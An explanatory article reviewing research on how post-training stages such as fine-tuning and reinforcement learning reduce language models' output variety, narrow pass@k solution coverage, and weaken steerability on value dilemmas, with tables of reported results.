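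Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as designed to collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure comes from maximising the average reward and that the penalty only opposes it. The formula supports the second view, since a very large β returns the model to its starting probabilities. But the penalty can only preserve variety that the starting model has, and the small values of β in common use preserve little of it.

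### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

None of these accounts covers supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses neither ratings nor rewards. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much each stage contributes to the loss of variety. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. They measured variety by using a separate network to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then taking the average distance between these lists.

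The checkpoints belong to three lines with the same base model. Think models reason at length before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
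| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. In story writing, a measure of lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A simple count of repeated phrases would not have detected this loss of variety.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to their training examples, which came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, for Think and from more sources for Instruct. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct fine-tuning started from the Think model after its SFT. The 38% is what was still missing after this second round of fine-tuning had restored about 40% of the lost variety. The small effect of DPO on the Think model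 also doesn't show that DPO is harmless, because the model had little variety left after SFT.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Tülu 3 70B to continue poems. The continuations' diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the drop in diversity therefore came during SFT, before preference training. Typicality bias may explain much of the drop during DPO, but it can explain the drop during SFT only indirectly, for instance if people chose the example responses for their familiar style or if preference-trained models wrote them.

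The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because reinforcement learning changed them less. They solved 50 to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for the final Think model. Their rewards had little to do with some of the tasks. In story writing they kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

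### Narrow examples and larger models

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the examples directly in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They fine-tuned models with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 short stories of the same kind, covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. The more topics the training set covered, the more varied the topics of the model's own stories were. Because the sets were the same size, this is stronger evidence than the Olmo comparison that narrow examples cause narrow outputs.

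The same mechanism could explain a surprising effect of model size. Springer and colleagues compared base models with their official post-trained versions in two families. The Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time", and another model labelled features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of the labels, which is high when many labels occur about equally often. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. An earlier benchmark paper, NoveltyBench, first reported this decline with size in post-trained models.

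A larger model can fit its fine-tuning examples more closely, so it reproduces their narrow range more closely. Consistent with this, Springer and colleagues found that models that predicted the fine-tuning data better wrote less varied stories, and that adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further.

The decline with size is less clear in the models trained for the study. After ordinary SFT, their entropy was essentially flat, at 6.86 for 0.6 billion parameters, 6.64 for 1 billion and 6.88 for 2.5 billion. Entropy in the corresponding base models rose from 8.24 to 8.56, so the gap between base and SFT models was wider at the two larger sizes than at the smallest, but it did not grow steadily. These models cover a much smaller range of sizes than the public ones, but the public models may differ in more than size, because their developers did not necessarily give every size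 the same post-training.

Springer and colleagues also propose separating the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it well. During pretraining, short labels for topic, place and characters precede each passage, and the model learns to predict them. The labels are still present in SFT, but the model isn't trained to predict them, so its choice of subject stays close to what it learned in pretraining. To write a story, the finished model first generates labels, then a story that matches them. At 2.5 billion parameters, this raised entropy from 6.88 to 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap to the base model, while scores on reasoning and knowledge tests barely changed. When the same model skipped the labels, entropy fell to 7.01, so much of its variety was accessible only when it chose a subject first.

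### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

A base model's answers can vary because many of them are wrong. Suppose it answers a mathematics question 16 times. Eight answers are correct, some using one method and some another, and the other eight each contain a different mistake. If post-training makes all 16 answers correct and keeps both methods, variety drops without the loss of a correct method. If only one method remains, the model has also lost a correct method.

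To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured variety among all 16 responses and among only the correct ones. The part of the drop that also appears among correct responses is genuine narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

| Task | Share of the drop that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
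| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

The result for HumanEval depends on the measure, because the network that compares meanings may rate two quite different programs as similar. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the programs' structure instead, the Think model's correct solutions looked much more alike.

Even base models gave few distinct correct answers on some tasks. On GSM8K, the base model got eight or nine of 16 answers per question correct, but these amounted to only about 1.7 different ones. After post-training, about 15 were correct, but they amounted to only 1.3 to 1.6 different ones. The loss of variety is modest and the gain in accuracy is large, but the loss reduces the benefit of sampling several solutions to a hard problem.

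Stories and jokes have no such check. A base model's stories may vary partly because some are off topic, and Springer and colleagues note that many base-model outputs are of low quality. The Think line's average loss of 62% is therefore an upper estimate of how much *useful* variety disappeared.

### Can a prompt bring the variety back?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can restore much of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues, who tested different changes, conclude that the problem cannot be fixed only at inference, when the finished model is in use.

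Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, is to ask a model for several responses along with their probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so asking for one joke gets one particular joke, but asking for five gets a typical set of five different jokes. Asking for probabilities is meant to make the model also imitate the spread of answers in its pretraining data. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the US states this way, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text.

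Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety across poems, stories and jokes as asking for one response at a time. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", a model that wrote one story at a time kept writing about a woman named Elara who had left her partner. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

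The most quoted figure for Verbalized Sampling is that it recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This figure comes from poems by Tülu 3 70B after DPO, which scored about 30% for diversity with Verbalized Sampling and 10.8% with single requests, compared with 45.4% for the base model. It measures the amount of variety and doesn't show that the model wrote the same kinds of poems as its base model.

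The stated probabilities may not matter much. Thirty people per task rated how different pairs of responses were, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response at a time | A list of responses | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 89.8% of the possible answers, and also asking for probabilities lowered this to 84.3%. Asking for probabilities seems to help more with poems and stories than with short lists of facts.

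Karouzos and colleagues instead stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, to test whether the reasoning was making their answers alike. Variety hardly changed, although accuracy dropped on every checkable task and fell by about a third on the hardest. The largest gain in variety they mention, in story writing, was 0.046, compared with the 0.34 that post-training had removed. This is good evidence that the reasoning format did not cause the loss, but their broader conclusion about inference goes beyond what they tested, because they never asked a model for several answers at once.

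Both sets of results can be true because the studies used different requests. Karouzos and colleagues sampled answers separately from an unchanged request, and the answers remained similar. Zhang and colleagues changed the request so that the model wrote each answer with the previous ones in view and could avoid repeating them. Springer and colleagues tried a similar approach on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and found that asking for several stories in one conversation increased variety, though not to the level of the base models. Prompting can therefore recover much of the lost variety, but it doesn't change the model's default behavior.

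Changing the decoder settings works less well. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and measured how many outputs were valid and how varied the valid ones were. They tried many possible next tokens, completed the text from each, and used another model to judge the results. Tokens that led to good results often ranked far down the list of probable tokens, mixed with ones that led to bad results. Any rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens therefore drops good options or admits bad ones, and raising the temperature makes both the good and bad low-ranked tokens more likely.

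Ranking every valid token above every invalid one would not guarantee outputs that are both valid and varied. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a simplified model that has such a ranking and in which probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If nearly all outputs must be valid, variety is at most about half its maximum after one free choice. This limit halves with each further choice, reaching about a thousandth of the maximum after ten.

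In one simple test, when Llama 3.1 8B named a random US state, it ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones but gave the states very unequal probabilities. A rule given only the number of valid tokens at each step could produce every state evenly with no errors.

The coffee jokes give evidence for both parts of suppression, since variety falls sharply between the base model and the assistant, and a different prompt brings much of it back. The variety that no prompt has recovered is harder to classify, because the base model's score may partly reflect poems that nobody would want.

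### When less variety is an improvement

A person who asks for one summary of an article loses little if the model gives other people very similar ones. Karouzos and colleagues found some of the largest losses of variety in summaries, but also large gains in quality. On two sets of news articles, the base model's summaries won 26 to 48% of the judge's comparisons, while the final Think and Instruct models' summaries won 83 to 95%.

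The choice between the base and post-trained models is harder for stories. The post-trained models won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model, but the number of effectively different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Someone who reads only one story probably gets a better one after post-training. Someone who wants ideas for a novel, or a magazine that receives hundreds of submissions written with the same model, may be worse off. The judge compared stories in pairs, so the win rate could not reflect this loss of variety.

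Variety matters most when a model's answers will be used together as a set. Zhang and colleagues had two models each write 1,000 competition mathematics problems, then fine-tuned three smaller models on the problems and on solutions written by another model. Without this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems from Verbalized Sampling raised it to 36.1%. Simulations of survey respondents or donors also need variety, because a population in which everyone gives the typical answer doesn't resemble a real one.

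On questions about contested values, a narrower range of answers may mean that some views have disappeared. The Think line lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a collection of conversations about such topics. Karouzos and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their measures which views are missing. A model could score high on variety by phrasing one opinion in many ways, or low by expressing opposing opinions in similar language.

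Training can make a model's answers both more varied and better. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained assistant, to answer each prompt under several numbered roles. A response earns a reward for differing from the most similar other response, but only if its quality is above a threshold set by the original model's own answers. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the new model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original. Its average score on seven tests of general ability also rose by 10.3 percentage points. Without a role, the model gives a single ordinary answer, which is better for a question such as when Albert Einstein was born.

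## Correct solutions that reinforcement learning makes rarer

Karouzos and colleagues found that after post-training, Olmo 3 solved far more mathematics problems but gave fewer distinct correct answers to each. This matters little as long as one correct answer remains. However, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make every correct answer to some problems so rare that a model no longer solves them, even though it used to occasionally. Average accuracy hides this loss because the same training makes the model much better at most other problems.

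### Accuracy over many attempts

Researchers look for such losses with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training lowers that rate to zero, the model will never solve the problem.

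Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model solves each of the first eight in 30% of attempts and each of the last two in 2%. Training raises the rate to 80% on the first eight and lowers it to zero on the last two.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 85.3% | 80.0% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks once, but the base model solves more of the test given 16 attempts.

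### Where the starting model overtakes the trained one

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems about images. Their mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most test sets and 1,024 on the competition sets AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The starting models for programming and images had already received some post-training.

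The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

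Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH500, an easier set:

| Training steps | 821 problems, pass@1 | 821 problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

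These figures don't support the paper's broader statement that base models consistently win at large k. After 150 steps, the trained model solves only about seven fewer of the 821 problems than the base model. On MATH500, all six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried beat the base model at 256 attempts. The steady decline with further training is better evidence, and it also appeared on the training problems.

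The gap remained even at temperatures that made the trained models' outputs as varied as the base model's, so a small, uniform drop in probability does not fully explain the missing solutions.

### Why rare solutions disappear

RLVR can reward only answers that the model samples. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers each time a problem came up, a common choice. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates how often a group of eight contains no correct answer at all:

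| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with no correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 98% |

When all eight attempts at a problem fail, the group earns no credit, so it doesn't push the model towards a wrong answer or protect the rare correct one. Meanwhile, rewards on other problems keep changing the weights that produce the correct answer. If those changes make that answer less likely before it turns up in a group, it is less likely to be sampled later.

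In the experiment with 2,000 training problems, each problem came up about ten times in the first 150 steps, and the model attempted it about 80 times in total. A solution with a steady success rate of 2% would have a 20% chance of never appearing in 80 attempts, and one with a rate of 0.2% would have an 85% chance.

By step 450, pass@256 had dropped by 2.9 points on the training problems and by 5.2 points on the 821 test problems, which the model never saw in training. The drop on the test problems must come from what the model learned on other problems, so part of the damage is a change in how it approaches problems in general, such as settling on a few common methods.

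Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, prove that ideal training under a KL penalty cannot lower pass@k, so drops in pass@k come from limited sampling and shared weights. In practice, a weak penalty doesn't necessarily help. When Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower.

Models also lose alternative solutions to problems they still solve. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts the different correct solutions, beyond the first, that a model finds in eight attempts. After training, this number fell by 98–99% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 42–72% in larger ones. In some cases, pass@8 rose at the same time.

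### The invisible leash

Two models can have the same pass@k while solving different problems, so Wu and colleagues compared models question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. The questions covered mathematics, science, logic, programming and factual recall, and most comparisons allowed between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question.

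| Trained model | Parameters | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more than it gained. Wu and colleagues call this an invisible leash, because training made existing successes more reliable but didn't take the model far beyond them. Some gains and losses are due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may miss it in any one test. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain 16 gains against 23 losses, but it can't explain 48 against 175.

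The starting models here had already been through some post-training. ProRL, for example, began from a small Qwen model that had been trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The counts therefore measure only the effect of the reinforcement learning stage.

Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other with DAPO, a form of RLVR. On Minerva, the DAPO model answered 40.8% of questions correctly in one attempt and the SFT model 36.0%. With 256 attempts per question, the DAPO model reached 55.2%, below the starting model's 63.2%, while the SFT model reached 66.9%. SFT can teach a model solutions it would never have sampled before. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k at every k they tested.

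### Longer training and new solutions

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) make the main reply. They argue that earlier studies trained models too briefly, and on subjects such as mathematics in which the starting models had already been heavily trained. Using their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that it solved problems the starting model never solved, even with the largest number of attempts they tested.

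Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, reexamined these puzzles with up to 16,384 attempts. They first made the checking program more tolerant, because it often rejected the starting model's answers for their form, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. On a set of questions about dice, the starting model solved none in four attempts but all of them within 8,192, while ProRL solved them all within 32. On one type of graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 88% on the first attempt, while the starting model solved none in two attempts and 90% in 4,096.

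ProRL kept some of its advantage even in this test. On a task called boxnet, it solved 49.2% of problems within 16,384 attempts, while the starting model solved 34.5%. So RLVR can make a model solve problems that its starting model fails to solve in thousands of attempts, as Liu and colleagues say. But the same trained model stopped solving more than three times as many questions as it newly solved.

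Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine familiar steps into solutions it rarely produced before. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with longer puzzles built on that form. Qwen2.5-1.5B still learned to use the form. The base model could write such expressions, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues from results of this kind that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does more than change the probabilities of complete solutions the model already had. If a model has the parts of a solution, rewarding it on simpler problems can teach it to assemble them.

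The number of samples per problem also matters. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL v2 stopped improving after 3,000 training steps and eventually got worse with more training of the same kind. Sampling 512 answers per problem instead brought new gains. This fits Zhou's arithmetic, because a correct solution that the model produces 1% of the time appears in only 8% of groups of eight but in 99.4% of groups of 512.

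### Could the extra successes be lucky guesses?

When a model gets many attempts at each problem (large k), it may reach the right answer by accident. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, and 8,192 guesses would include it 99.97% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model that spreads its answers widely will be right by luck more often, and Wu and colleagues found that RLVR consistently made final answers less spread out. In their comparison on AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of problems in 8,192 attempts, and an earlier version of ProRL solved 83.3%. Because lucky guesses could affect this gap, it is weak evidence about reasoning.

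*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as correct only if its answer is right and another model judges its reasoning to be correct. It finds that base models often reach right answers through flawed reasoning, which inflates their ordinary pass@k, while the trained model scores well even when its reasoning must pass every one of several checks.

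Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning to check whether correct answers were lucky guesses. For each model, they examined the GSM8K problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. These samples are small, but they show that rare correct answers often come from sound reasoning. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing is much harder because a program has to pass a series of tests.

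Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, suggest a stricter measure, the share of problems a model solves in at least a chosen fraction of its attempts. A threshold of, say, 1% would exclude most lucky guesses on AIME but keep the 2% solution from the example above.

### When a rare solution is worth keeping

A correct answer that appears once in 4,000 attempts is useless to someone who cannot recognise it. For most users, a model that solves a graph-colouring puzzle on the first try is better than one that needs thousands of tries. Rare solutions become valuable when a program can check them quickly, as with software tests or formal proofs. They also matter when developers want to train the model further, because later reinforcement learning can build only on answers the model still produces.

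Whether the loss counts as suppression also depends on the starting rate. If a model solved a problem with sound reasoning in 2% of attempts and RLVR brought that close to zero, training has suppressed a solution the model could produce. If it succeeded once in 8,192 attempts, it is doubtful that it ever had the skill, and a single success is too little evidence to measure a drop. Giving the trained model a hint, or retraining it for a few steps on other problems of the same type, would help show whether a lost method is still there.

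### Results from 2026

The largest test so far suggests that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but only up to a point. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a base model with one trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training, then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues describe this as discovery followed by sharpening. They think the early rise came from unlocking abilities that pretraining had left dormant, so even on their account much of the discovery is elicitation. Unlike the smaller models that Yue and colleagues followed, this one levelled off instead of declining. Scale may not be the reason, because its training also differed in other ways, including extra weight on unlikely tokens.

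*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but that losses increasingly offset these gains as training went on. Some of the gains may not be new abilities, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem still fails all 256 attempts about 8% of the time.

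Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested this possibility on 20 released models with up to 32 billion parameters, using eight attempts per problem. He examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. He gave the starting model another 56 attempts at 121 of them, and it solved 87. Most of the other differences did not recur when he generated new answers, or were only in how the models wrote the answer. Five of the 144 (3.5%) remained as real differences in physics. Yang also found that much of the apparent improvement under tight length limits came from finishing answers within the limit. With a higher limit, the starting models closed most of that gap without additional training.

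All these models had learned to reason at length before the reinforcement learning began, so there was probably less left to discover than with Tang and colleagues' base model. Yang's trained and starting models were about equally likely to solve problems the other had missed, which gives little sign of a large net loss. However, eight attempts are too few to detect the disappearance of very rare solutions.

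RLVR can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, as it did with boxnet and Countdown, so the original claim that it never does is too strong. But most of the measured improvement comes from producing existing solutions more reliably. The losses of correct solutions are clearest in small models and long training runs with few samples per problem. Nobody has yet shown them at the scale of the leading commercial models, whose developers rarely release the versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

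## Value positions a model can no longer adopt on request

No program can check the answer to a question of values, and several answers may be reasonable. An assistant that favours one by default can still serve people who hold another view if it changes its answer when they ask. Asking restored much of the lost variety in jokes and stories. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training can also remove a model's ability to change sides on request. They trained models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, and the models eventually chose that side even when instructed to choose the other.

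The term "default collapse" describes a model's ordinary answers concentrating on one perspective. Such a model can still be fully steerable, adopting another view whenever prompted to.

### Training towards one side of a dilemma

The dilemmas came from an existing benchmark, *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,953 questions about everyday choices. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. They cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's theory of cultural differences: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, achievement versus care for others, long-term versus short-term thinking, and indulgence versus restraint. Each question has two answers, one for each end, or pole, of its dimension.

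One question is about how detailed a trip's itinerary should be. The answer that favors avoiding uncertainty is to plan specific dates, times and locations, while the one that favors tolerating it is to leave the plans open. Neither answer is wrong, so if a model can no longer give one of them, that can't be because it has learned the correct one.

For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each pole, which made 12 runs per model. They trained all three models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the answers for the chosen pole. In separate runs, they trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Llama-3.1 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They held out 1,536 questions for testing, made up of all the questions about work and family and a third of those from the five other domains,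 such as education and the arts.

They took three measurements at each saved checkpoint. The default is the share of test questions on which the model prefers the trained pole's answer when the prompt names no perspective. For steerability, the prompt describes one pole as a principle that the model must follow "without exception". A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the matching answer for both poles. For recognition, the prompt describes a pole and asks which answer fits it better, and the model must again be right for both. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of questions in the last two tests, and always picking the same side would succeed on none.

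### The default changes first

After SFT, Llama-3.1 chose the trained pole by default on 100% of test questions, up from 50%. The starting figure is 50% because it averages runs towards opposite poles. Steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, and recognition fell from 76% to 11%. The results were almost the same for work and family, so the models had learned to favour a value, not just particular answers.

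The effects also appeared in free-form answers, although the models were trained only on multiple-choice questions. Another model rated each of these answers from 1 to 7. In the table, 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the trained pole (third column) or the requested pole (last column).

| Training updates | Steerable questions, multiple choice | Free-form default | Free-form answer when asked for the opposite pole |
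|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

After 1,314 updates, the models almost never picked the opposite pole's answer when given two options. On average they still argued for that pole in their own words, but much less strongly than before. GPT-4.1 mini's free-form answers weakened later, only at the last two checkpoints.

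DPO gives the clearest evidence that a model's default can collapse while the model remains steerable. The default collapsed almost completely at every strength of the KL penalty, but steerability stayed above 80% with a strong penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25% with a weak one (β = 0.05). Someone who tested only the default would have missed this difference.

In RLHF, a strong enough penalty also preserved the models' default positions. The models chose the trained pole on 52% of questions with the stronger penalty (β = 0.2), compared with 90% with the weaker one (β = 0.02). Steerability on multiple-choice questions declined during training at every setting, and declined faster when the penalty was weaker.

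Free-form steerability in RLHF did not follow this pattern. The final models scored 4.31 with β = 0.1 and 5.38 with β = 0.001, so the stronger penalty gave the worse result. This may be because the penalty in this experiment applied only to the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, which left the model free to drift in other ways. At β = 0.1, the final models gave the two answers a combined probability of only 19%, and the judge rejected 31% of their free-form responses as malformed. These runs seem to have damaged the models more generally, so their results are poor evidence about values.

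Disagreement among the people who supply the preferences offered limited protection. Dierking and colleagues simulated it by reversing the preferred answer on some of the training questions. With β = 0.001, the trained pole's share of default answers was 92% when no preferences were reversed and 93% when a quarter were. With a quarter reversed, the reward model still scored the majority's preferred answer higher on nearly every question. With 45% reversed, it did so on only about two thirds of the training questions, and the trained pole's share was 70%.

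### "Can't" and "won't"

Dierking and colleagues call it a "can't" failure when a model cannot identify which answer the instruction calls for, and a "won't" failure when it can identify that answer but still gives the other one. The test compares only the two listed options, so neither failure involves a verbal refusal, such as when an assistant withholds an accurate answer by declining to respond.

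On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed the recognition test. On a smaller set, it recognised the right answer but didn't give it. Unwillingness to follow the instruction therefore explains few of the failures.

However, "can't" may be too strong for the rest. The models scored 11% on recognition, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that they kept picking one side regardless of the question about the two answers. The test doesn't show whether a model has lost the meaning of a pole or has a trained habit that overrides the question. The free-form answers suggest a habit, since a model that argues for a pole must have some representation of what that pole stands for.

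A model can also follow an instruction without passing the recognition test. The starting Llama model was steerable on 88% of questions but recognised the right answers on only 76%. The gap was wider when Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with 719 political survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. The starting model was steerable on 46% of these test questions and passed the recognition test on 13%. Training towards one group's positions lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%, so the two abilities evidently don't have to fall together as they did on the cultural dilemmas.

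### Lost or only disconnected

Dierking and colleagues tested whether the ability would return by training the final Llama models from SFT on recognition questions for both poles, without steering instructions. The table gives the results on the test questions.

| | Starting model | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
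| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

Most of the recovery came after a few updates. The default mostly stayed in place, although it fell to 35% in the run trained towards short-term thinking. In free-form answers, the models again followed instructions towards either pole, at least among the responses the judge accepted as valid. A developer could therefore keep a chosen default and repair steerability separately.

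The quick return of steerability suggests that the ability had survived, but recognition training also teaches it. The training prompts resemble the steering prompts, and steerability ended higher than in the starting model. On the political questions, it reached 66%, compared with 46% in the starting model, so at least part of the improvement was new. Giving the starting model the same recognition training would show how much the training adds when there is no lost steerability to restore.

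Work on other kinds of forgetting makes it more plausible that a model retains value positions it can no longer adopt on request. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that a drop in performance after further training often doesn't mean the model has lost the knowledge. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on random labels to make them forget a skill. Probes on the models' internal states still did about as well on the task as before this training.

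Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how training can hide many facts at once. They taught a small model facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with the answers for each group drawn from separate lists, such as different sets of possible home towns. They then trained it only on new people whose answers came from B's list. The model's recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and later declined slowly.

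The collapse happened because every new example pushed the model's internal states in the same direction, towards B's list. The facts about A were still distinct from one another, but answers from B's list now scored higher. Subtracting the shared shift removed the collapse entirely. The slow decline remained because it came from separate changes to individual facts. Palit and colleagues count only this decline as real loss.

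They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. When they removed the largest direction from the change training made to each weight matrix, most of the old facts came back, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

One-sided value training resembles the experiment by Palit and colleagues, since all the training answers favor the same pole. If it also produces a shared shift, the same edit should restore steerability in the models that Dierking and colleagues trained. Success would be better evidence than recognition training that the opposite position survived, because the edit uses no examples of that position. This is only an analogy so far, because Palit and colleagues studied facts and not values.

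The multiple-choice results count as suppression under the definition used here. The starting model gave the requested answers on most questions, while the trained models almost never gave the opposite pole's answer, although they could still argue for it. The weaker free-form arguments are harder to classify, because the trained models may have lost some of the skill needed to write them.

### A target for how often each view appears

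Dierking and colleagues also propose a change to the training objective that would stop the default from collapsing in the first place. The developer chooses a target distribution, such as half the answers for each pole, and training pays a second penalty when the mix of perspectives departs from it:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model − γ × KL divergence from the target mix

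Here γ sets the strength of the new penalty. They prove that under ideal training each perspective's share becomes

new share ∝ (share without the target)^(β/(β+γ)) × (target share)^(γ/(β+γ))

The result is a compromise between what earns the most reward and what the developer asked for. Within each perspective, the answers have the same relative frequencies as they would after ordinary training.

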